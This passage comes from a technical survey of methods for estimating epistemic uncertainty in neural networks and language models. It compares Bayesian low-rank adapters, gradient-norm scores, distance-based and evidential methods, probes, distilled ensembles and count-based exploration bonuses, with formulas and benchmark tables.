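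Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) object in *BLoB* that Laplace-LoRA estimates the widths only after training has fixed the centre. BLoB learns both together. Each entry of the adapter matrix $A$ has a mean and a standard deviation, while each entry of $B$ is a single number. Every training step draws a random $A$, computes the loss and adjusts the means, the standard deviations and $B$. A penalty for departing from the prior keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero, while fitting the data reduces them where noise would hurt predictions.

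$B$ stays free of noise because noise in both matrices would make early training fluctuate too much.

BLoB needs a separate forward pass for each sampled adapter. The "mean only" column below shows results from a single pass with the learned means, and the last column shows results from Wang and colleagues' own run of Laplace-LoRA, also on Llama 2 7B.

| Test | One adapter | BLoB, mean only | BLoB, 5 samples | BLoB, 10 samples | Laplace-LoRA |
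|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Winogrande: accuracy | 69.0% | 70.9% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Small Winogrande: calibration error | 29.8% | 20.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy: accuracy | 85.7% | 86.7% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 80.1% |
| ARC-Easy: calibration error | 13.1% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 33.3% |

Using the mean alone was more accurate, but sampling improved calibration. Yang and colleagues had reported a calibration error of only 5.4% for Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so the method's performance seems to depend heavily on training settings.

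Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds random noise to the matrix $A$ of a trained adapter (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*). It scales the noise so that the product $BA$ varies equally in every direction that $B$ can reach. One number, $\sigma$, sets the amount of noise for all layers. A search finds the largest $\sigma$ that changes the log loss on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%.

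On the six question sets combined, TFB with ten samples lowered the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 4.74% to 1.05%, and accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.45%. Processing the test set took 118 seconds with the original adapter and 1,114 seconds with TFB. Adding noise only in the last layer cut the time to 182 seconds, and the calibration error was 1.14%.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference. The proof shows that for any chosen strength of the prior penalty, some tolerance gives the same width. It doesn't show that a tolerance of 0.3% matches the Bayesian posterior, so the developer still has to choose the scale.

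More recent methods extend the approach to larger models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 84% lower calibration error on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, with about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA.

### Better calibration or better knowledge of gaps?

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, can also correct overconfidence. It divides all of a model's answer scores by one constant, fitted on held-out questions. Because the constant is the same for every input, the method adds no information about which inputs the model knows little about.

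Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared it with Bayesian adapters on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These are their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 81.9% | 10.5% | 0.637 |
| One adapter, temperature scaling | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.506 |
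| Ten adapters | 81.5% | 10.0% | 0.616 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 82.3% | 4.9% | 0.516 |
| BLoB | 81.6% | 4.6% | 0.506 |
| TFB | 81.6% | 4.7% | 0.535 |

A single constant did as well as the Bayesian methods, so the methods' good scores on such tests are weak evidence that they measure epistemic uncertainty. Samplawski and colleagues add that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on several of the usual question sets. For example, it raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge questions from 91.2% to 91.8%.

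Samplawski and colleagues varied the Winogrande training set from 160 to 10,234 questions. The Bayesian methods gave better-calibrated predictions than ordinary adapters when trained on the smallest sets, but all methods gave similar results with the largest. This pattern would be expected if the Bayesian methods capture uncertainty that more data removes, although overfitting also declines with more data.

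Samplawski and colleagues also tested active learning on a task of matching a plotted curve to its formula. Each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added ten more, which the Bayesian methods chose using BALD and the others using entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the entropy-based ones. But each method also made its own final predictions, so part of the gain may come from averaging over samples rather than from choosing better examples. They suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because the curvature is hard to estimate from so few examples.

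Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory at inference than the other methods, and the gap grew with model size. The sampling methods ran their ten passes one after another, so they needed no more memory than a single adapter.

### The squared gradient norm

Grünefeld and colleagues take the simplification further by assuming that every weight has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that no two weights are correlated. The Laplace formula then becomes

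$$g^{T}(\sigma^2 I)g = \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input, dropping it doesn't change how inputs rank by epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate is then the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability, which takes one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified model to compute. The aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. For a whole answer, the method averages the probabilities of its tokens and takes the gradient of that average.

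Grünefeld and colleagues give two main reasons for ignoring curvature. The first is that developers seldom release a language model's training data, so an outsider would have to estimate $H$ from other text. Weights that this text happens to use then look well determined. The researchers tested this on a small language model trained to sort newsgroup posts, using curvature in its output layer. Estimates from computer posts alone made the model look too certain about computer posts and too uncertain about politics and religion. The equal-width estimate had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the estimate from all topics, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for estimates from single topics.

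The other reason is that the loss of a large network has almost no curvature in most directions. The prior then determines the width of the posterior in those directions, and weight decay corresponds to a prior that is equally wide in every direction.

But the directions with high curvature matter even though they are few. The Fisher information is built from gradients on the training examples, so familiar inputs tend to have gradients in those directions. In the two-weight example, equal widths raise the variance for the familiar long, sourced answer from 0.020 to 2, as high as for the comparison about which the data contain no information. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training with small random batches tends to shrink gradients on well-learned examples. This would partly address the problem by lowering those examples' scores without any curvature correction.

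In classifiers small enough for direct sampling of the posterior, the rank correlation between the squared gradient norm and the sampled variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. As the network grew on one task, the correlation fell, then recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. On a nonlinear regression task, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation.

They then used the estimates to predict whether four language models, from OLMo 1B to Microsoft's Phi-4, had answered questions correctly. TriviaQA tests factual recall, while TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The table gives mean AUROC over the four models.

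| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (squared gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric, $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The combined score performed best on TruthfulQA, but most of its performance came from the aleatoric part. Adding the gradient norm raised AUROC by about 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA, the gradient norm alone performed about as well as guessing.

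Grünefeld and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a false statement as firmly as a true one, so its uncertainty about a factual answer may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. On TruthfulQA, the model has learned both the popular belief and the correct answer, and the conflict between them makes its output more sensitive to changes in the weights.

The formula suggests another reason. For a yes/no answer, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the underlying score. If the score's gradient stays the same, raising $p$ from 50% to 99% makes the squared norm of the probability's gradient over 600 times smaller. Confident mistakes will therefore tend to get low estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although developers would most like to find these mistakes.

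The method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives that generate extra answers. For Llama 2 7B, it took 0.12 seconds per question, compared with 11.3 seconds for semantic entropy. The scores can't be compared between models, because each model has its own unknown $\sigma^2$. When Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a classifier to three models' scores and tested it on the fourth, the classifier did no better on average than guessing. A developer therefore needs labelled answers from each model to set a threshold.

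For the reference model, with the same rank-8 adapters as before, the costs are roughly these:

| Account | BLoB, 10 samples | TFB, 10 samples | Squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | about 10% more fine-tuning time | none, but a search over 500 examples | none |
| Extra memory for weights | 21 MB | under 3 KB | none |
| Total compute per token (operations) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
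| Delay | 1 to 10 times one model | 1 to 10 times one model | about 1 second after the answer |

The last delay is for a 2,000-token question and a 500-token answer on the hardware described earlier. The backward pass also needs memory for intermediate results, and each of the ten samples needs its own attention cache.

### One neighbourhood of one solution

All these methods describe networks close to a single trained one, so they miss any disagreement between separate solutions. In the earlier example, where half of all trained networks give "yes" 95% and the other half 5%, the variance between networks is 0.2025. A Gaussian around a network that gives 95% captures only how far that figure could shift, and if the standard deviation is three percentage points, the variance is 0.0009. The loss of spread between late-branched models also suggests that nearby networks miss much of the disagreement.

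Samplawski and colleagues found that sampling with BLoB, TFB and a related method often outperformed deep ensembles, and that these methods took less time to train. Their ensembles consisted of ten adapters on one pretrained model, so the results show that sampling around one adapter can be better than training several. The comparison didn't include ensembles of separately pretrained networks.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue, more modestly, that even if the squared gradient norm is only roughly Bayesian, it still ranks inputs by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights. This ranking can help users decide which answers to check first, but an answer can be insensitive to such changes and still be wrong.

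Bayesian adapters such as Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and TFB cover an even narrower range of weights, because they treat the pretrained weights as certain. Like LoRA ensembles, they will probably miss errors inherited from pretraining. A Laplace approximation over every weight would also account for uncertainty about the pretrained weights, but estimating its curvature properly requires the pretraining data.

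## Estimates from one forward pass: features, probes and distilled ensembles

Sampling and gradient methods need extra passes for every answer. Other methods use less compute by working from the features that a single forward pass already produces. Some measure how far those features are from those of the training data, and others train a small model to predict errors or disagreement.

### Distance from the training data

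An ordinary classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Its confidence depends on how far the input's features lie from the boundary between classes, and an unfamiliar input can lie far from that boundary, as Liu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020).

Their example is a chatbot that handles weather queries, although users can type anything. They show that the forecast with the best worst-case Brier score is a weighted average of the model's prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, where the weight on the model's prediction is the chance that the input is familiar. If the model gives 95% to one of four commands, but the input has a 50% chance of being familiar, the forecast for that command should be 60%, the average of 95% and 25%.

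Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), changes two parts of the network. It constrains the hidden layers so that the features $h(x)$ keep unlike inputs apart:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower limit prevents the network from merging different inputs, and the upper limit prevents it from exaggerating trivial differences. A layer with a skip connection outputs $x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as its input, with $\alpha$ below 1, the layer preserves at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the distance between any two inputs. SNGP limits $\alpha$ by spectral normalization, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as rescaling each weight matrix by its largest singular value throughout training. That value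 is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ten layers keep at least 35% of the distance, but eighty layers could keep as little as 0.02%.

SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. The similarity between two inputs with features $h$ and $h'$ is $k = \exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical features and close to zero for distant ones. If 99 ratings, each with a noise variance of 1, all have the same features, the variance at distance $d$ from them is $1 - 0.99\,e^{-d^2}$. This is 0.01 at distance 0, 0.64 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 3.

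An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row for every training example. SNGP avoids this by passing the features through $D$ fixed random cosines, $\Phi = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b)$, and applying a Laplace approximation to the output weights. For class $k$, the variance is

$$\Phi^{T}\Big(I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}\Phi,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ on training example $i$. This has the same form as the Bayesian linear head tested on reward models, with cosines in place of the raw features.

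A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), says the goal is a practical baseline that needs few changes to training, rather than a closer match to the exact Gaussian process. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP with the language model BERT on detecting chatbot requests outside a list of known intents. They report that SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble and kept the accuracy and speed of a single network.

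### One Gaussian for each class

Another approach leaves the output layer alone and measures distance after training. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c\, -(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the input's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector for class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The distance measures each feature's deviation from the class average relative to how much that feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 1 in the second adds 100.

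The full method also adds a small perturbation to the input and combines scores from several layers. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, suggest that it needed such additions because it didn't constrain the features. Their own method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with skip connections and spectral normalization, then fits a separate Gaussian to each class:

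$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $z$ is the feature list and $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the classifier's output serves as the aleatoric estimate, which is meaningful only for familiar inputs.

Training on larger portions of a set of handwritten digits raised the density but left the entropy about the same. An epistemic estimate should respond to additional data in this way, but dropout variance doesn't necessarily do so.

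These are their AUROC scores for recognising unfamiliar images, with networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are other collections of small photographs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
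| Five networks, disagreement | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble with a fifth of the compute. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues got a much worse result for DDU in 2026 when they repeated the comparison between CIFAR-10 and house numbers with a different network. DDU scored 0.852 and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.919. The two methods scored almost the same on another set of photographs (0.842 for DDU and 0.841 for the ensemble), and DDU scored higher on one of two medical sets (0.884 and 0.860). On four tasks that required a label for every pixel, such as marking roads in aerial photographs, DDU's uncertainty tracked errors less closely than the ensemble's. DDU's success probably depends heavily on which features the network learns.

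### Feature collapse

Distance methods fail when a network maps an unfamiliar input to the same region of feature space as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may give a fox the features of a dog, because telling foxes from dogs would not have helped with the training task. The legal answer with an invented court case, from the discussion of small heads, is another example.

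*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. A Gaussian process on the features of a plain network gave low uncertainty even far from both crescents. When the network had skip connections and spectral normalization, the Gaussian process's uncertainty was close to ideal.

In a larger network, collapse appears as overlapping densities. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on digits and then showed them pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without skip connections or spectral normalization, but not in a network with both. A developer can run this check only with unfamiliar inputs they already have, and a network that passes it with clothing may still collapse on other inputs.

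### Distance in language models

Constrained layers can't solve a further problem with text. Two questions about the populations of two villages may differ only in the village name, yet the model may be able to answer one correctly and not the other. Even if the features preserve the distance between the questions perfectly, that distance is small. Distance therefore measures how similar a question is to the training data, which only partly indicates whether the model can answer it correctly.

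Distance methods are better suited to sorting text into known classes, especially if there are enough labelled examples. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, found that DDU's scores became very rough when they cut a toy training set from 2,000 points to 200. They replace the Gaussians with a local average over the nearest training examples, and estimate the variance of the predicted probability as

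$$\tau^2(x) = \frac{C}{N}\,\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $p(x)$ is their density near $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the nearby labels, and $C$ is a constant. If the density falls to a hundredth, the standard deviation rises tenfold. They report that their method outperformed others on text classification as well as images. The formula has a weakness, however. If all the nearest labels agree, $\sigma^2$ is zero and so is the epistemic estimate, however far away those neighbours are.

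Applying these methods to every token a large language model generates would be impractical. With 8,192 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a separate Gaussian for each token would take 17,000 GB. Storing the features of all 15 trillion training tokens for a nearest-neighbour search would take about 250 million GB. If the reference model instead sorted text into ten classes, the Gaussians would take only 1.3 GB.

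### Evidential networks

An evidential network is trained to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty in one forward pass. It outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single probability for each class. For a yes/no question, this is equivalent to outputting the number of imaginary observations that support each answer. Five for each and 500 for each both give a 50% prediction, but the distribution is much narrower with 500, which indicates lower epistemic uncertainty.

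Critics object that the data don't determine how much evidence the network should report, because training examples have labels for the answer but none for the evidence. A fair coin shows the problem. One common training loss is the log loss averaged over the network's distribution:

| Reported evidence for heads and for tails | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.746 |
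| 49 and 49 | 0.698 |
| unlimited | 0.693 |

The loss keeps falling as the network outputs more evidence, so the network with the lowest loss outputs unlimited evidence after ten million coin flips, and also after only ten that happened to split evenly.

Developers usually add a penalty on evidence. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution with no evidence, the best total is exactly $1/\lambda$ observations, which is 10 for a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 100 for a $\lambda$ of 0.01. The correct total is the number of flips, so each input would need its own $\lambda$. With a single $\lambda$, a network flexible enough to fit each input separately outputs the same evidence for an input seen ten times as for one seen ten million times. Its output therefore can't be used to estimate how often an input was seen, or even to rank inputs by that number.

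One way to address this objection is to tie the evidence directly to the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) changes how the network's outputs determine the distribution and adds feature density, using spectral normalization to keep the density meaningful. However, much of the information about how familiar an input is then comes from the density, which DDU provides without an evidential output.

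### Probes for what a larger model knows

A probe is a small classifier trained on the features of a frozen network. Ahdritz and colleagues used probes to distinguish tokens that a larger model could predict from tokens that no model could. They took tokens on which the small model's entropy was 2 to 3 bits and labeled them using the comparison described earlier. A token was knowable if the larger model's entropy was near zero, and unknowable if it was also 2 to 3 bits.

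Some shortcuts would have made the task too easy, since any model tends to be uncertain after a full stop, for example. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore balanced the two classes and matched them on the immediately preceding tokens. They trained linear probes only on Wikipedia articles, usually with features from the middle layers, and also tested them on other text. The table gives AUROC.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from LLaMA 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from Pythia 12B |
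|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Computer code | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Using the small model's entropy as the score gave only 0.54 and 0.59 on Wikipedia. The features evidently contain information about what is knowable that the output entropy doesn't.

The test was easier than real use because it left out tokens between the two classes. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from 85% to about 75% for LLaMA 7B. The test also balanced the two classes, which ordinary text doesn't. If a tenth of uncertain tokens are knowable and the probe is right 75% of the time on both classes, only a quarter of the tokens it flags as knowable really are.

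The labels also depend on the larger model. If both models lack a fact, the labels mark the token as unknowable, so a probe learns to miss the gaps that the two models share. The developer of the largest model has no larger one to supply labels.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried a test that needs no labels. They take one of the model's likely next tokens, put the prompt and that token before the original prompt as a separate document, and run the model again. A model that merely lacks a fact should tend to copy the hint. The score is the lowest entropy over several such hints. With LLaMA 7B, AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for ordinary entropy. With Pythia models, the test was barely better than guessing. It also needs an extra pass for every hint.

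### Predicting the error and subtracting the noise

*DEUP* (2021), short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the main model's loss on examples held out of training. If $e(x)$ is the predicted loss and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the aleatoric part, the epistemic estimate is

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

In the earlier example, $e$ is the same for the coin flip and the word *kichwa*, but subtracting $a$ leaves zero for the coin and the full 0.693 nats for the word.

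This estimates reducible loss. Because it compares predictions with true answers, it can include error that every member of an ensemble shares. However, the noise $a(x)$ is seldom known for free text. If it is about the same for every input, a developer can ignore it and rank inputs by $e(x)$ alone. If it varies, that ranking will mark noisy inputs as gaps in knowledge. The error predictor can also be wrong about kinds of input missing from the held-out examples.

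### Paying for disagreement once

A developer who has trained an ensemble can run it over a body of text, record the disagreement at each token and train a small head to reproduce it. Scoring a billion tokens with five copies of the reference model takes $7\times10^{20}$ operations, about 1/9,000 of the compute for pretraining one of them. Once the head is trained, the other four members are no longer needed. But distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the ensemble, and the head has to extrapolate to inputs unlike the text it learned from.

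*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses draft models to avoid training several large models. Some systems already run these small models to speed up a large one. A draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass.

With $K$ drafts $q_1,\dots,q_K$, their average $\bar q$ and the large model's prediction $p$, the estimate splits exactly in two:

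$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the gap between their average and the large model. The values below, in nats, are for two drafts and a large model that gives "yes" a probability of 95%.

| Probability of "yes" from each draft | Disagreement | Gap | Estimate |
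|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.495 | 0.830 | 1.325 |

In the middle row, the large model may have learned something that the draft models haven't. The estimate is the same whether the large model's confident answer is right or wrong.

Park and colleagues represented the epistemic uncertainty of a large model, Llama 3.1 8B, by making three copies of it with random noise in the weights. They trained a proxy model to match the copies' average prediction. They then trained six 3-billion-parameter draft models on the large model's answers to school mathematics questions, giving each draft model a separate share of the data. The separate shares were needed because draft models that differed only in their starting weights showed almost no disagreement.

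Training the drafts reduced the error in estimating the noisy copies' uncertainty by 38% and raised the rank correlation from 0.878 to 0.917, but it didn't help detect wrong answers. AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 with TokUR, which runs noisy copies of the large model itself. The trained drafts' main advantage was calibration, with an error of 5.8%, compared with 7.6% for untrained drafts and 6.5% for TokUR. The noisy copies stay close to one trained network, so even drafts that imitated them perfectly would miss much of the disagreement between independently trained models.

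Park and colleagues call the added inference compute negligible, but by their own accounting this is true only if all the drafts are running anyway. TokUR needs three passes through the 8-billion-parameter model, or 24 billion parameters per token. Six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one pass through the large model use 26 billion, 8% more than TokUR, though the paper elsewhere says 25% less. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the total is 14 billion, which is 42% less than TokUR but 75% more than the large model alone. The AUROC with these smaller drafts is 0.778.

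### One network that generates the members

In *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) train a hyper-network to turn random numbers into the weights of a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. Each set of weights acts as one ensemble member and generates several images. The variation between the members' average images estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average variation within members estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

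On medical scans, the method took 49 minutes to train, compared with 441 for an ensemble of ten diffusion models, and image quality was about the same. Generating 1,000 predictions took 3.2 minutes with the method and 3.3 with the ensemble, so the method saves training time but almost no inference time.

Chan and colleagues argue that the generated weights stay varied because many sets of weights fit the data. But the training loss doesn't reward variety, and a hyper-network that ignored its random input could fit equally well. In their toy experiment, the variation shrank as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. The design would be hard to use for large language models. If the hyper-network's last layer is an ordinary dense one with only eight inputs, that layer needs 560 billion weights to generate 70 billion.

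### Calculating the variance of an ensemble nobody trains

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, train one network to predict how much an unlimited ensemble would disagree. They rely on a theory of very wide networks, in which the similarity of two inputs, $\Theta(x,x')$, is the product of the network's gradients on them. For inputs $X$ in the training data, and members with a suitable random start, the ensemble's variance is

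$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

Inverting $\Theta(X,X)$ is infeasible for large datasets. But the subtracted term equals what a network would predict at $x$ if it were trained to output each training input's similarity to $x$, so ordinary training can replace the inversion.

In the linear model with two weights, for example, the similarity is $x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$ and the only training input is $(1,0)$. The query $(0,1)$ has zero similarity to the training input, so the trained network predicts zero and the variance is $1 - 0 = 1$. For the query $(1,0)$, the label and the prediction are both 1, so the variance is $1 - 1 = 0$. These are the correct variances for an ensemble whose starting weights have variance 1.

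Training a new network for every query would be far too slow, so the method approximates this by training one network that takes the query as a second input. As a further approximation, it uses gradients from the last layer only.

The experiments used four sets of small images, mostly digits and letters. The method's average AUROC for recognising unfamiliar images was 0.966, compared with 0.940 for an ensemble of 15 networks, 0.923 for an ensemble of three and 0.857 for Monte Carlo dropout. It rose to 0.986 when the training queries included unlabelled images from the test distribution. Going from three networks to 15 added only 0.017, so the method's advantage over the ensembles probably comes partly from the approximations rather than from a better estimate of ensemble variance. The method also guided exploration in a 3D maze, where it was the only method tested that found the goal in every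 run.

Random network distillation is a simpler method. It trains a network to match the outputs of a frozen random one and uses the remaining error as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. It scored 0.944 in the same image tests. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the method's error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble under idealised assumptions.

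### What a user of a finished model may lack

The resources needed to run these methods on the reference model vary widely. The figures in the table are for Gaussians with ten classes and six draft models, each an eighth of the reference model's size. They exclude the proxy model that Park and colleagues trained.

| Account | Gaussians on features | Linear probe | Six drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | one pass over the labelled examples | one pass each through the model and a larger one | fine-tuning six small models |
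| Extra memory for weights | 1.3 GB | 16 KB | 105 GB |
| Extra compute per token scored (operations) | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 1.05 × 10¹¹ |
| Extra delay | under 1 millisecond | negligible | about 0.05 seconds for a 500-token answer |

For someone who didn't train the model, access can matter more than compute:

| Method | Needed besides the finished model |
|---|---|
| SNGP, DDU | labelled training data and retraining with constrained layers |
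| Mahalanobis distance | labelled training data |
| Evidential network | labelled training data and retraining with a new output and loss |
| Probe | access to the features, and a larger model to label text |
| In-context test | output probabilities only |
| DEUP | held-out examples with correct answers, and an estimate of the noise |
| Draft models | output probabilities, and small models with the same vocabulary |
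| Hyper-network | training data and training from scratch |
| Contextual similarity distillation | training inputs, without labels |

A user who has a model's weights but not its training data can fit Gaussians to their own labelled examples. The distances then measure how unusual an input is compared with those examples, which may have little to do with what the model learned. If a hospital fits the Gaussians to its own patient notes, for example, a question about a famous novel would get a large distance even if the training data covered the novel well, and a routine-looking note about a drug absent from the training data would get a small one.

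## Pseudo-counts and the trouble with density models

Distance from the training data measures how unusual an input is, but not how many similar examples the model has learned from. Counting those examples is a more direct measure of what the model has yet to learn. Most work on these counts comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent has to decide which parts of its environment to explore.

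### Why counts measure ignorance

Suppose an agent in a game tries an action $n$ times and averages the rewards. If the rewards vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a $\sigma$ of 10 points, the average is uncertain by 5 points after four tries and by 1 point after 100. More tries reduce only this epistemic uncertainty, and the individual rewards still vary as much as before.

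An exploration bonus is extra reward for trying what the agent knows little about. The standard deviation of the average suggests a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent explores. The bonus raises the estimated value of an action towards the highest value that is plausible given the evidence. If the action turns out to be poor, its count $n$ rises and the bonus falls. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) recounts a 2008 proof by Strehl and Littman that, in a world with a limited number of states, an agent with such a bonus will with high probability act close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

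A bonus of $\beta/n$ would fall too fast. After 100 tries, it would be a hundredth of its starting value, while the standard deviation would still be a tenth of its own. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no bonus limited to $\beta/n$ can give the same kind of guarantee. The paper also compares several bonuses on 60 Atari games, and the square-root version did best after 200 million frames.

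### Counting inputs that never repeat

An exact count is useful only if inputs recur. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each game frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves about $10^{1593}$ possible images. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token questions. Nearly every new input therefore has a count of zero, whether it is a slight variation on a familiar question or the first question in an unfamiliar language.

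Bellemare and colleagues derive a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible input. Let $p$ be the model's probability for an input $x$, and $p'$ its probability for $x$ after one more training update on $x$. They assume that these probabilities behave like frequencies, with an unknown count $N$ and an unknown total $n$:

$$p = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad p' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

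The first equation gives $n = N/p$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$N = \frac{p(1-p')}{p'-p}.$$

If $p = 1/100$ and $p' = 2/101$, both $p(1-p')$ and $p'-p$ equal $99/10{,}100$, so the count is 1. In general, a larger rise in probability after one update indicates a less familiar input.

A density model that generalises can give a positive pseudo-count to an input it has never seen. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions were in Welsh and 10 others were about tax, and that the model treats language and subject as independent. It gives a Welsh question about tax a probability of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Updating on one such question raises the probability to $(11/101)^2 \approx 0.0119$, so the pseudo-count is 5.3 even though the true count is zero. This pseudo-count is reasonable only if seeing Welsh questions and tax questions separately prepares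 the system for Welsh questions about tax.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in line with the true count. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them differed from the true ratio.

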